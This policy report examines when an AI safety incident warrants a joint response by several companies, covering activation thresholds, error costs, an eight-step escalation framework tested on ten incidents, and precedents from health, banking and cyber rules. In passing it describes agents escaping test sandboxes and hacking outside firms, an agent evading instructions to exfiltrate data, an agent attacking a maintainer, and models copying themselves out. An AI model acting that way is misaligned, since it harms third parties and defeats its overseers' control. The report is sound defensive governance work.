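# When an AI Safety Incident Calls for a Joint Industry Response

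## What a joint response is and why most incidents do not need one

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that models they were testing had broken into real computer systems outside the company. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents (models that take actions through software tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Each AI company investigated its own models.

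That is the normal way to deal with an AI safety incident, and for most incidents it is enough. A few need several organizations to act together, and someone has to identify them, often under time pressure and with incomplete evidence.

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or breaks the limits its operator set in a way that could cause harm. A near miss is an event that causes little or no harm but could easily have become an incident. For example, if an agent escapes its test environment, that is an incident even if the agent damages nothing. If a firewall blocks the attempt, it is a near miss. A provider is a company that develops an AI model and makes it available to others.

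A joint response is containment, repair and communication that several organizations carry out under an agreed arrangement. Two security teams that phone each other during an incident are cooperating, but they are not running a joint response unless they have agreed who does what. Activation is the decision to start a joint response, and an activation criterion is a condition that, alone or with others, justifies that decision.

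### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they were one activity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, pulls them apart. The Forum is a non-profit through which six large AI developers work on safety and security. It compares the three activities along four dimensions:

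| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight of safety across the industry | Containment and repair |
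| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Companies can share findings without a triggering event. They do so because they expect something useful in return, and the Forum warns that they will stop if they fear a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive edge. Reporting starts with a specific event that meets defined criteria. A law or an order usually requires it, although companies can also report voluntarily. The Forum would handle most near misses through voluntary sharing, because it thinks reporting rules broad enough to cover them would generate so many reports that the serious cases would be hard to find.

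Response is the operational work of containing an incident and recovering from it. In the Forum's brief, the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead this work. Outside help may come from lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector bodies. The brief does not list rival developers as a source of help, though it does not rule them out. It describes one company responding with outside help, which is different from a joint response.

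An incident can call for sharing information with other companies without also calling for containment or formal notice to authorities. Suppose a provider is testing an agent that gets around its instructions and tries to send data to an outside website, but a firewall blocks the attempt. There is nothing to contain, and few authorities would want formal notice of a blocked request. But other companies' models may well get around their instructions in the same way, so researchers there would want to see the steps the agent took.

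Suppose instead that someone had mistyped a setting, and the agent wiped files on one of the provider's own test servers. The provider would have to respond by restoring the files and correcting the setting, but others would have little to learn and there would probably be nobody to notify. An incident can also call for reporting alone. A company might find in March that a model harmed a customer in January, through a well-known fault that a routine update has since removed. The company may still owe an authority a report, though there is nothing left to contain.

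### Why one company is usually enough

In most incidents, the company whose model misbehaved already has what it needs to respond: the logs, the engineers who know the system, and the power to switch it off. Large developers also have response procedures. In a description published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds, designated response leads and on-call rotations. In September 2026, the company was also rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). When the fault is in one company's configuration, bringing in competitors would add little, and it would slow the response and reduce confidentiality.

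The volume of incidents is another reason to reserve joint responses for a small share of them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic, along with outside researchers, were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior. Most of those are presumably minor, but if there were 20,000 episodes and only one in a thousand led to a joint response, the companies would still have to start twenty. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about reporting, where overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. An unnecessary joint response is more disruptive than an unnecessary report because it takes engineers at several companies away from other work, while a report only takes someone time to read.

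Leaving incidents to one company has a weakness: an incident that looks local may also be affecting other companies. A provider can't tell from its own logs that a competitor had the same failure on the same day. Companies therefore have to share incident information continuously if anyone is to decide sensibly whether to activate a joint response.

### What the Forum's agreement covers

The AI industry has a standing channel of this kind. In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They do not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Hugging Face or any Chinese developer.

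The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to the models or to manipulate them. Members can pass on details of likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

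None of the three categories is specifically for incidents. If a member's agent broke into another company, the member could presumably use them to share the flaw that let the agent out or the hacking ability that the episode revealed. But no category specifically covers when the incident happened, who was affected, or whether it is still going on, which are the facts that someone deciding on a joint response would ask for first.

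The Forum also limits what recipients may do with the information. Its May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety guidance, running monitoring systems, and finding and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. The entry on incident response covers preparation, allowing members to strengthen their plans by working out procedures and countermeasures "in advance". A member that learns of a flaw can fix it in its own systems under several of the nine uses, but a decision by three members to suspend the same kind of test on the same afternoon does not clearly fit any of them.

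The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that the channel had helped members secure their models by letting them exchange information such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts, meaning requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends in biology or cybersecurity. It planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The update gives no counts, dates or cases, so an outsider cannot tell whether a warning takes an hour or a month to get from one member to another. A month may be fast enough for general learning, but it would make a warning useless in a live incident.

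### The missing rule

The announcement, the progress update and the brief contain no rule for starting a joint response. Members may share information and prepare, but the Frontier Model Forum leaves open when they should begin to act together and who would decide that. The omission is a little odd because the Forum itself cautions that a mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as a capacity to act on them, and the same is true of a channel for sharing information. The brief, published two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closes by urging the industry to settle its arrangements before a major incident forces decisions under pressure.

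An activation rule does not need a new institution, so the time it takes to build one does not justify the omission. Six companies that already have a secure channel could agree on a page of conditions for using it. Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. This advice is reasonable, but it does not rule out adding an activation rule to an existing channel.

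Several other efforts have started or advanced since, and most are for sharing or reporting. On September 10, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed three briefs newer than the one from May, on agent security, multilingual evaluations and biological tools. A coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would require participants to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for incident reporting so that lessons would not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The accord that six AI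 companies signed with President Trump in September deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The US government has come closer to a joint response, though for a different problem. In July it set up a group of AI developers and essential-service providers to share information on software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find and to coordinate responses to them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In this case AI finds the flaw, and the group's concern is the bank or hospital running the flawed software. The cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) has a playbook that separates routine operations from "enhanced coordination", a distinction that activating a joint response also requires. But the playbook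 does not cover AI safety topics, including risks to life, health and property, according to GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.

After the break-ins, OpenAI joined over 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response effort, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. By mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was saying that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's story on his remarks, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), gives no indication of what would trigger a joint response, and neither Anthropic nor Google immediately commented.

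No AI industry body appears to have published an activation rule by early December 2026. Any exception would most likely be in detailed technical guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) or the drafts for the findings exchange. The three companies could also have agreed on a rule privately.

### What activation changes

Suppose four providers test risky models inside the same commercial sandbox, a program that isolates other programs from the network, and one provider discovers that a model escaped through a flaw in the sandbox. If the providers have only an information-sharing agreement, that provider fixes its own setup and sends the others a description once its lawyers approve it. The others then each decide what to do.

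With activation, named contacts at the other three companies and at the sandbox's maker hear about the flaw within a period agreed beforehand, probably hours, and before anyone fully understands it. One person coordinates the response. All four providers stop the tests that run in that sandbox and check their old logs for earlier escapes. The maker writes a patch, and the companies withhold public details until they have installed the patch, to avoid giving attackers a working method. A conscientious company might take any of these steps unprompted, but activation lets the other companies count on it to do so.

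Pausing work is the most burdensome part of a joint response. According to Parekh, OpenAI had by late September paused training on its most capable models twice since July, which shows that a company will stop work on its own. But one company's pause doesn't address the same flaw at a competitor, and competitors that agree to pause together may have to consider antitrust law. Claims Journal reports that Lehane sees no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, while Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give AI companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats including loss of control, but that exemption might not protect an agreement to halt tests.

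Four grounds could justify activating a joint response. The first is that similar incidents strike several providers at about the same time, which may point to a common cause, such as a fault, component, supplier or attacker. The second is a vulnerability shared by several providers' systems, even if nobody has exploited it yet. The third is a cascade, in which harm spreads from one organization to others that depend on it or are connected to it. The fourth is that a law, or the public's interest in having the harm stopped and explained, requires action from more than one organization, regardless of what the companies would have chosen.

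## How an activation rule works: gates, thresholds and the cost of error

An on-call engineer can't decide from the four grounds alone whether to alert three competitors. Someone must first turn each ground into checks that people can run on a few hours' evidence. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for coordinated frameworks so that each party knows when and how to escalate.

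Large AI developers already have rules of this kind for their own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Each requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. But Mengesha finds no explicit triggers in them for less clear-cut events, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and then fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

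### The parts of a rule

An activation rule needs a signal, such as an alert from a monitoring system, a complaint from a victim or a message from an outside researcher. How the rule defines a signal limits what it can catch. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), calls an event a control incident when an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that undermines its operator's rules or safeguards. The definition does not require harm, so an agent that only switched off its own logging could qualify. But "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a joint-response rule that accepted only control incidents would miss an attack in which hackers hijacked agents at three providers.

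Signals next go through gates, which are questions used to discard a signal or send it on, such as "Was an AI system involved?" It makes sense to start with questions that are quick to answer, because most signals are minor and don't justify a day's work each. Discarding a signal is risky, though, because people rarely look at it again.

Some gates need a threshold, the value at which a criterion counts as met. "Several providers have the same problem" becomes usable once it reads, say, "two or more providers within 72 hours". People also have to be able to check the threshold in time. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give a bad example from the EU AI Act, under which an incident can be serious if it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer cannot decide overnight a question that could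 take a court several months. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable stand-ins beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum worries that if a reporting deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause, the company will submit a premature and unreliable report. An activation rule that waited for a root cause would risk activating too late, because the engineers might need the other companies' logs to find it.

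A rule also has to specify how its conditions combine. It can require any one of them, all of them, or a set number, such as two out of three. Finally, it has to list the possible outcomes. Most of the rules discussed here have at least three: discard the signal, send an alert, or start a joint response. In an alert, the other companies learn of the problem and check their own systems, but nobody has to stop work.

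### Triggers that fire before harm

Some events are dangerous enough that a rule can skip most of the gates. An unconditional trigger starts the response as soon as a specified type of event occurs, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Health authorities have long used such triggers for diseases like smallpox.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give three conditions that together justify one for AI. There is little time to intervene; severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts; and no single party can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. They pick three events that they think qualify:

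- A model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone takes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained model, and all that anyone needs to run a copy), and the developer cannot confirm that it has contained the theft.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct an AI system or shut it down.

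An activation rule that waits for harm can fail when model weights are stolen. The developer may see a large transfer leave its network, but it cannot see what the thief does afterwards. By the time someone traces an attack back to the stolen model, the copies could be anywhere. Yet Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

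An economic argument also supports acting early. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping options open has value in itself when an action has uncertain consequences and might do irreversible damage. Gomez and colleagues apply this to incidents. If responders treat a serious incident as minor, they may lose the chance to contain it, but they can always downgrade a minor incident they took too seriously. The team therefore scores how much of the pre-incident situation cannot be restored, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent), and bases the early decision on the worst score that fits the first reports. It gives separate scores for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the system's technical state and repairing the effects on society. Responders can often tell within hours whether they have stopped the process, but the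 effects on society may stay unclear for years.

This argument may only go so far, since a response can itself do lasting damage, for example if a hospital has to switch off a system that its doctors rely on. It is also easy to imagine how almost any misbehaving agent could start a catastrophe, and a rule that counted every such scenario would activate far too often. That is a good reason to keep the list of unconditional triggers as short as Gomez and colleagues do.

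### What an error costs

For everything else, the people deciding have to weigh the chance of being wrong in each direction. A simple rule is to activate when

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the event is industry-wide, B is the loss that a joint response would avert if it is, and C is the cost of the response. Dividing by B gives the threshold: activate when p is greater than C/B.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing tests, searching old logs and installing a patch would cost the four providers that share a sandbox $5 million in total. If the flaw affects all four, acting together would avert $200 million in losses. The threshold is 5/200, or 2.5%, so the companies should activate a joint response even if there is a 95% chance that only one of them has a problem.

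B is easy to overstate because it covers only the loss that the companies would avert by acting together, beyond what they would have averted separately. If the sandbox's maker was going to send everyone a patch the next morning anyway, B includes only the damage that a joint response would prevent overnight.

An alert should have a much lower threshold than a full response because it costs much less. If an alert costs $50,000 in staff time and would avert $40 million of the $200 million, because some companies would find and fix the flaw on their own, it is worth sending whenever p is above 0.125%, or one chance in 800. The full response would then avert another $160 million for another $4.95 million, so its threshold is about 3.1%, slightly higher than before. With these numbers, the companies would discard a signal below 0.125%, send an alert between 0.125% and 3.1%, and start a joint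 response above that. The alert also improves the estimate of p, since four companies that have searched their logs know a lot more than one.

A single company's threshold can be much higher. If the four providers split the $5 million equally, each pays $1.25 million. But much of the $200 million might be losses to customers and the public. If each provider stands to save only $10 million for itself, its own threshold is 12.5%, five times the collective threshold. At a 5% chance, the joint response is worth it overall, but none of the four has a financial reason to join. Mengesha describes this as a general problem with preparing for AI failures, because the benefits are spread thinly while the costs fall on whoever has to slow down.

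This is a strong argument for agreeing on the rule before anyone knows who will have to pause. Mengesha goes further and proposes a public registry in which AI labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Companies might put up a bond and lose it if they failed to act on the trigger they had declared. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players pay into a common pot to prevent a disaster. When players are unsure how much money is needed, they stop contributing, even if they all want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. Companies would learn from a published activation threshold what to expect from one another, though not where the real danger lies.

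### Alarm fatigue

How well a low threshold works depends on the quality of the evidence used to estimate p. Suppose 2 out of 100 signals are real industry-wide events. A rule that catches 90% of real events and misfires on 10% of the other signals will produce, on average, 1.8 true alarms and 9.8 false ones, so about five out of every six alarms will be false.

On the figures above, the companies should still respond to every alarm. An alarm has about a 16% chance of being real, well above the 2.5% threshold. Over the 100 signals, the companies would spend $58 million on responses and avert $360 million in losses.

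People will not keep responding in the same way, though. An engineer who has dropped everything for five false alarms will respond more slowly to the sixth, and managers will start asking whether the pause can wait until Monday. These delays reduce B in the formula. B would have to fall from $200 million to below about $32 million before responding to every alarm stopped being worthwhile, but a response that arrives two days late could easily lose that much of its value. Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

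The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the share of signals that are real. Suppose the companies run the same rule on 20,000 episodes of odd model behavior, of which 20 are real. They would get 18 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. An alarm would have a 0.9% chance of being real, which is too low for a joint response but high enough for an alert. So the companies need to filter out most minor episodes before anyone applies the expensive test.

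They can also combine checks. The table below shows the results for the same 100 signals if each check catches 90% of real events, wrongly flags 10% of the other signals, and makes its errors independently of the other checks.

| Rule | Real events caught, out of 2 | False alarms, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.80 | 9.8 |
| Either of two checks | 1.98 | 18.6 |
| Both of two checks | 1.62 | 1.0 |
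| At least two of three checks | 1.94 | 2.7 |

Acting when either of two checks is positive is a reasonable rule for alerts, where false alarms do little harm. Requiring both to be positive nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost one in five real events. For a joint response, requiring two positive checks out of three looks best. In practice the gain would be smaller, because checks are rarely independent. For example, if all three rely on the same misleading log, they will all be wrong.

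### An eight-step framework for governments

Gomez and colleagues built a complete rule for deciding when an AI incident needs coordination between countries, and tried it on real incidents. The team was mostly from the AI governance taskforce of the non-profit Arcadia Impact. Their rule is a flowchart in which an assessor works through eight criteria in order to reach one of three outcomes: escalate, meaning that countries have to act together; alert, meaning that they should share information or offer help; or discard.

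1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor also records high, medium or low confidence. If the evidence is thin, the incident stays in the process while people look for more, since a false escalation causes disruption but a delay may let avoidable harm spread.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework has no exclusions of its own, but existing laws exclude some areas, such as military uses.
3. Has an immediate condition been met? These are the weapons help, stolen weights and loss of control described above. A single "yes" means escalation.
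4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The search goes back about 30 days for a technical cause, such as a shared model or component; 60 days for a similar deployment or group of users; and 90 days for the same behavior arising independently in different models, because that takes longest to notice. If there is a match, the assessor adds up the harm from the whole group.
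5. How bad is the harm? There are ten categories, from physical harm to privacy, and five levels of severity. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category means escalation.
6. Is the harm spreading across borders? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. If harm is still spreading along a path that crosses a border, the incident escalates when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it leads to an alert.
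7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others, even though the incident is no longer spreading? An example would be a corrupted financial dataset that other countries' systems depend on. This also means escalation.
8. Was it a near miss? The assessor sends an alert if the harm would have reached Level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries. Anything left over is discarded.

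After the two opening filters, this is mostly an "any one" rule, with four separate routes to escalation, any one of which is enough. Such a rule is good at catching important incidents, but each route adds false alarms. If each route independently escalated 10% of unimportant incidents, together they would escalate about 34%.

### How it did on ten incidents

The team ran ten incidents through the flowchart, asking at which gate each would have escalated and what evidence would have been available at the time. It then changed some facts to see which changes would alter the result. Five incidents escalated, two led to alerts and the team discarded three. The deciding gates below follow the paper's detailed account of each case.

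| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severity |
| xAI's Grok makes sexualized images of real people without consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| The agent platform Moltbook exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
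| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Out of scope |
| School shooting in British Columbia | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Severity of the whole group |
| Russian-linked poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | Severity of the whole group |

The framework worked best on severe incidents with a clear beginning and a traceable AI role. In the espionage case, Anthropic could document how the hackers used its model against critical infrastructure in several countries, and the severity gate was enough.

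It also handled near misses well. Researchers from the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's exposed database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours. The actual harm was only Level 2 or 3, but a malicious hacker could have raised it to Level 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might well have had the same weakness, so an alert seems right.

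The pattern check let the team assess the Russian campaign as a whole, but investigators had found the links between its parts only months or years later. By then a 30-, 60- or 90-day window would have closed, and the framework has no way to reopen one.

The clearest failure was in the severity scale. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. Yet the harm did not reach Level 4 in any category, because the Level 4 descriptions are based on tangible outcomes and don't fit distress or loss of dignity. The harm scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those up and gives no extra weight to harm to children. The team had the same problem with psychological harm to chatbot users, which is an ongoing condition with no single event to assess. Both cases escalated only because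 the harm crossed borders. Gomez and colleagues call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this type of harm.

The discarded cases also raise some concerns. The military systems were probably the most harmful of the ten, and the team suggests at least referring such cases to another body. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the accused had used AI. Under the framework's own instructions, an incident with such uncertain evidence should stay in the process, so discarding it is hard to justify. The team asks whether a "hold for investigation" status is needed.

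### How much the test proves

Ten cases is a very small sample, and the same people wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results. Many of the judgments could have gone the other way. The paper gives two accounts of the Grok case, crediting the severity gate in one passage and the spread across borders in another. It also calls the espionage case an immediate escalation, although its detailed walkthrough finds that none of the three conditions for immediate escalation applied. Tired engineers at four companies will surely disagree about which gate an incident went through, since even the team that designed the gates was inconsistent.

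None of the ten incidents, as they happened, set off an immediate trigger. Only a hypothetical version of the ricin case, in which AI had helped make the poison, did so. The most urgent part of the framework is therefore almost untested.

The test also cannot show how often the framework would raise false alarms. The team chose incidents that were already prominent, and measuring false alarms would have required a large number of routine ones. This gap is serious for companies dealing with thousands of odd episodes, because false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Gomez and colleagues recommend further exercises with policymakers and developers. It would also help to have several people assess the same incidents separately and see how often they agree.

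### From countries to companies

The framework's basic idea transfers easily from countries to companies, though its individual gates do not. Gomez and colleagues want countries to act together only when one country's response is not enough because the harm, the ability to respond or the control over how the harm spreads is divided among several. The same condition is a good description of when companies should activate a joint response.

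The near-miss gate needs almost no change, because it already tests whether the same failure could affect other developers. The framework lists this as a reason for an alert: if a control failed in one system, the developers of similar systems should know. The pattern check also carries over well, but a company alone can usually match only technical causes. Finding the same behavior in different models requires data from several providers.

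The immediate triggers transfer in part. If a developer loses control of an agent, the agent may be running on someone else's servers, and that company can shut it down. After a theft of weights, hosting platforms can refuse to carry the stolen model and other developers can look for the same thief. If one model has given real help with a weapon, other developers can test whether theirs would do the same. In each case the others should hear about it at once. They also need a joint response if there is something for them to do together, but after a weapons case there may be little to do beyond testing their own models.

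Severity alone does not work as a trigger. If an update makes one company's chatbot give medical advice that kills several people, the company can withdraw the update, and its competitors have nothing to contain. Gomez and colleagues accept the same point for countries, writing that a severe incident within one country's capacity is a domestic matter, yet their flowchart escalates any Level 4 harm. In a rule for companies, severity should count only when the incident also requires some outside action. Severity then raises B, which lowers the probability at which the companies should act.

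The gate for spread across borders needs the most rewriting. Governments can sensibly use harm in two countries as a trigger, because a regulator's powers mostly stop at the border. Counting affected companies the same way wouldn't work, since a bad update from a large provider could hurt several of its thousands of business customers and the provider could still fix the problem for all of them from one place. The gate also contains a narrower question that is worth keeping, which is whether containment requires someone else to act. It does for the shared sandbox, because the provider that found the flaw can't stop its competitors' tests or write the maker's patch.

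But the severity scale failed in the Grok and chatbot cases, and they qualified only because the gate was broad. A company rule with the narrower question would miss such harms unless it had a better way to measure them.

Permanent damage is a weaker reason for an alert between companies than between countries. It matters when it leaves several companies with work to do, as when poisoned data has ended up in many developers' models and each has to clean its data or retrain. Some of the framework's other reasons for an alert barely apply to companies. For example, a country may need help because it cannot force a foreign developer to fix something, but no company has that power over another.

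Gomez and colleagues keep the criteria separate from the threshold values so that users with different tolerances for risk can adopt the same flowchart. Companies acting together need to agree on the threshold values as well as the criteria. If one provider activates at 2% and another at 12%, they will disagree about every incident in between.

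## Activation rules already used in other industries

Several industries have agreed on thresholds that apply across organizations. Some only require notifying an authority, while others trigger joint work. The closest precedents for AI are two schemes that companies ran themselves, one for terrorist videos and one for software flaws. Governments have written more exact rules for disease outbreaks, banks and cyberattacks.

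### Disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain outbreaks. Annex 2 of the treaty sets the test. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza is always enough, and Gomez and colleagues modeled their own immediate triggers on this list. For other events, health officials answer four questions:

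- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are "yes", the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through the questions, though the answers may be "no". An AI rule could similarly list incidents that always get a full assessment but don't automatically set off a joint response, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test environment.

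With the 10% error rate assumed earlier for each check, requiring two "yes" answers instead of one cuts the share of unimportant events that lead to a notice from 34% to about 5%. The questions overlap, though, since a serious disease that is spreading abroad will probably lead to travel restrictions as well.

An international response starts when WHO's director-general declares a public health emergency of international concern, after hearing from a committee of experts, and not when WHO is notified of an event. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. WHO made eight such declarations between 2009 and 2024.

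The timing of WHO's emergency declaration for COVID-19 is still disputed. WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and its members disagreed, so the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of a declaration, as the committee put it in its statement. The committee asked WHO to consider adding an intermediate level of alert. Tedros declared the emergency on January 30, after a second meeting. Confirmed cases had risen that week from under 600 to more than 7,700.

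An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on January 22, 2020, about a week before it did. But the panel also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so an extra week's warning might not have changed much. The declaration came with recommendations that governments could ignore. AI companies that agree to a joint response should therefore agree on what they will do as well as when.

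The episode is also good evidence for having an alert level below a full emergency. When the only choices are a full emergency and nothing, people who are unsure tend to wait. Governments have since amended the regulations to add a "pandemic emergency" category, which took effect in September 2025. It sits above the existing declaration, so WHO still lacks the intermediate level that the committee wanted.

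### Computer failures at banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, uses numbers where Annex 2 uses judgment. It covers cyberattacks and computer failures at financial firms. Gomez and colleagues cite several of its thresholds:

- The incident affects more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients.
- It lasts longer than 24 hours.
- It affects at least two EU countries.
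- It costs more than €100,000.

Broadly, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the thresholds, although a malicious break-in that may lead to data loss can qualify without crossing a second threshold. The firm must then send its regulator a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major. The thresholds can be low because sending a notice takes little effort. A loss of €100,000 is minor for a large bank and clearly wouldn't justify making its competitors stop work.

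DORA also requires a firm to treat small recurring incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and would together meet the test. Suppose a faulty update takes a payment service down for an hour in March and again in June. Each outage affects 60,000 clients and costs €60,000, so neither crosses a threshold. If the outages affected different clients, the total is 120,000 clients and €120,000, which crosses two thresholds.

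This rule would be useful for AI incidents because a single odd episode often looks trivial. It also gives firms more time to find a match than the 30 to 90 days that Gomez and colleagues allow. But each firm adds up only its own incidents. If the same update had caused one such outage at each of two banks, neither bank would have had a major incident to report. An AI rule that copied DORA would therefore miss the cases that call for several companies to act. To catch them, the companies would have to pool their minor incidents and add them up centrally.

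### Large cyberattacks

In the United States, an interagency response to a cyberattack depends on whether the attack is a "significant cyber incident". Under a 2016 directive from President Obama, quoted in SecurityWeek, an incident qualifies if it is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to the country's economy, foreign relations or national security interests, to public confidence, or to Americans' civil liberties, health or safety.

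Officials also rate incidents from 0 to 5, using a scale in the annexes to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Level 0 is for an "unsubstantiated or inconsequential event." A Level 1 incident is unlikely to affect the interests listed in the test, and a Level 2 incident may affect them. A Level 3 incident is likely to affect them, which makes it significant. Levels 4 and 5 are for greater harm.

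The lower levels therefore depend on how likely the harm is, and the upper levels on how bad it would be. This makes it hard to rate an unlikely catastrophe. An incident with a 3% chance of shutting down the power grid may cause harm but is not likely to, so read literally, it belongs at Level 2, below a significant incident. Yet it could easily justify a full response under the earlier formula, which requires the expected benefit of acting to exceed the cost. AI companies should avoid the word "likely" in their own rule because the events they worry about most are often improbable.

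For a significant incident, the government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, in which agencies run the response together. A draft revision of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (CISA, 2025) divides the work into four parts: helping victims protect their systems, investigating the attackers, providing intelligence, and the victim's own recovery. Companies take part voluntarily. The public comment period on the draft has closed, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*.

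The government formed such a group in December 2020, within days of the discovery that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The hackers had been sending out the code since the spring, but a private security firm, FireEye, found it only after the hackers had broken into its own systems. A lower threshold for activation would not have helped, because nobody had a signal to assess before then. In March 2021, when hackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, the White House invited private companies to join a coordination group for the first time.

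The EU's NIS2 directive defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle, or that has a significant impact on at least two member states. National authorities then coordinate through the EU-CyCLONe network. In June 2025, EU governments adopted a new blueprint that describes who does what in such a crisis. The capacity criterion is more useful for AI companies because it concerns whether an organization needs help. The two-state criterion has the same weakness as counting affected companies.

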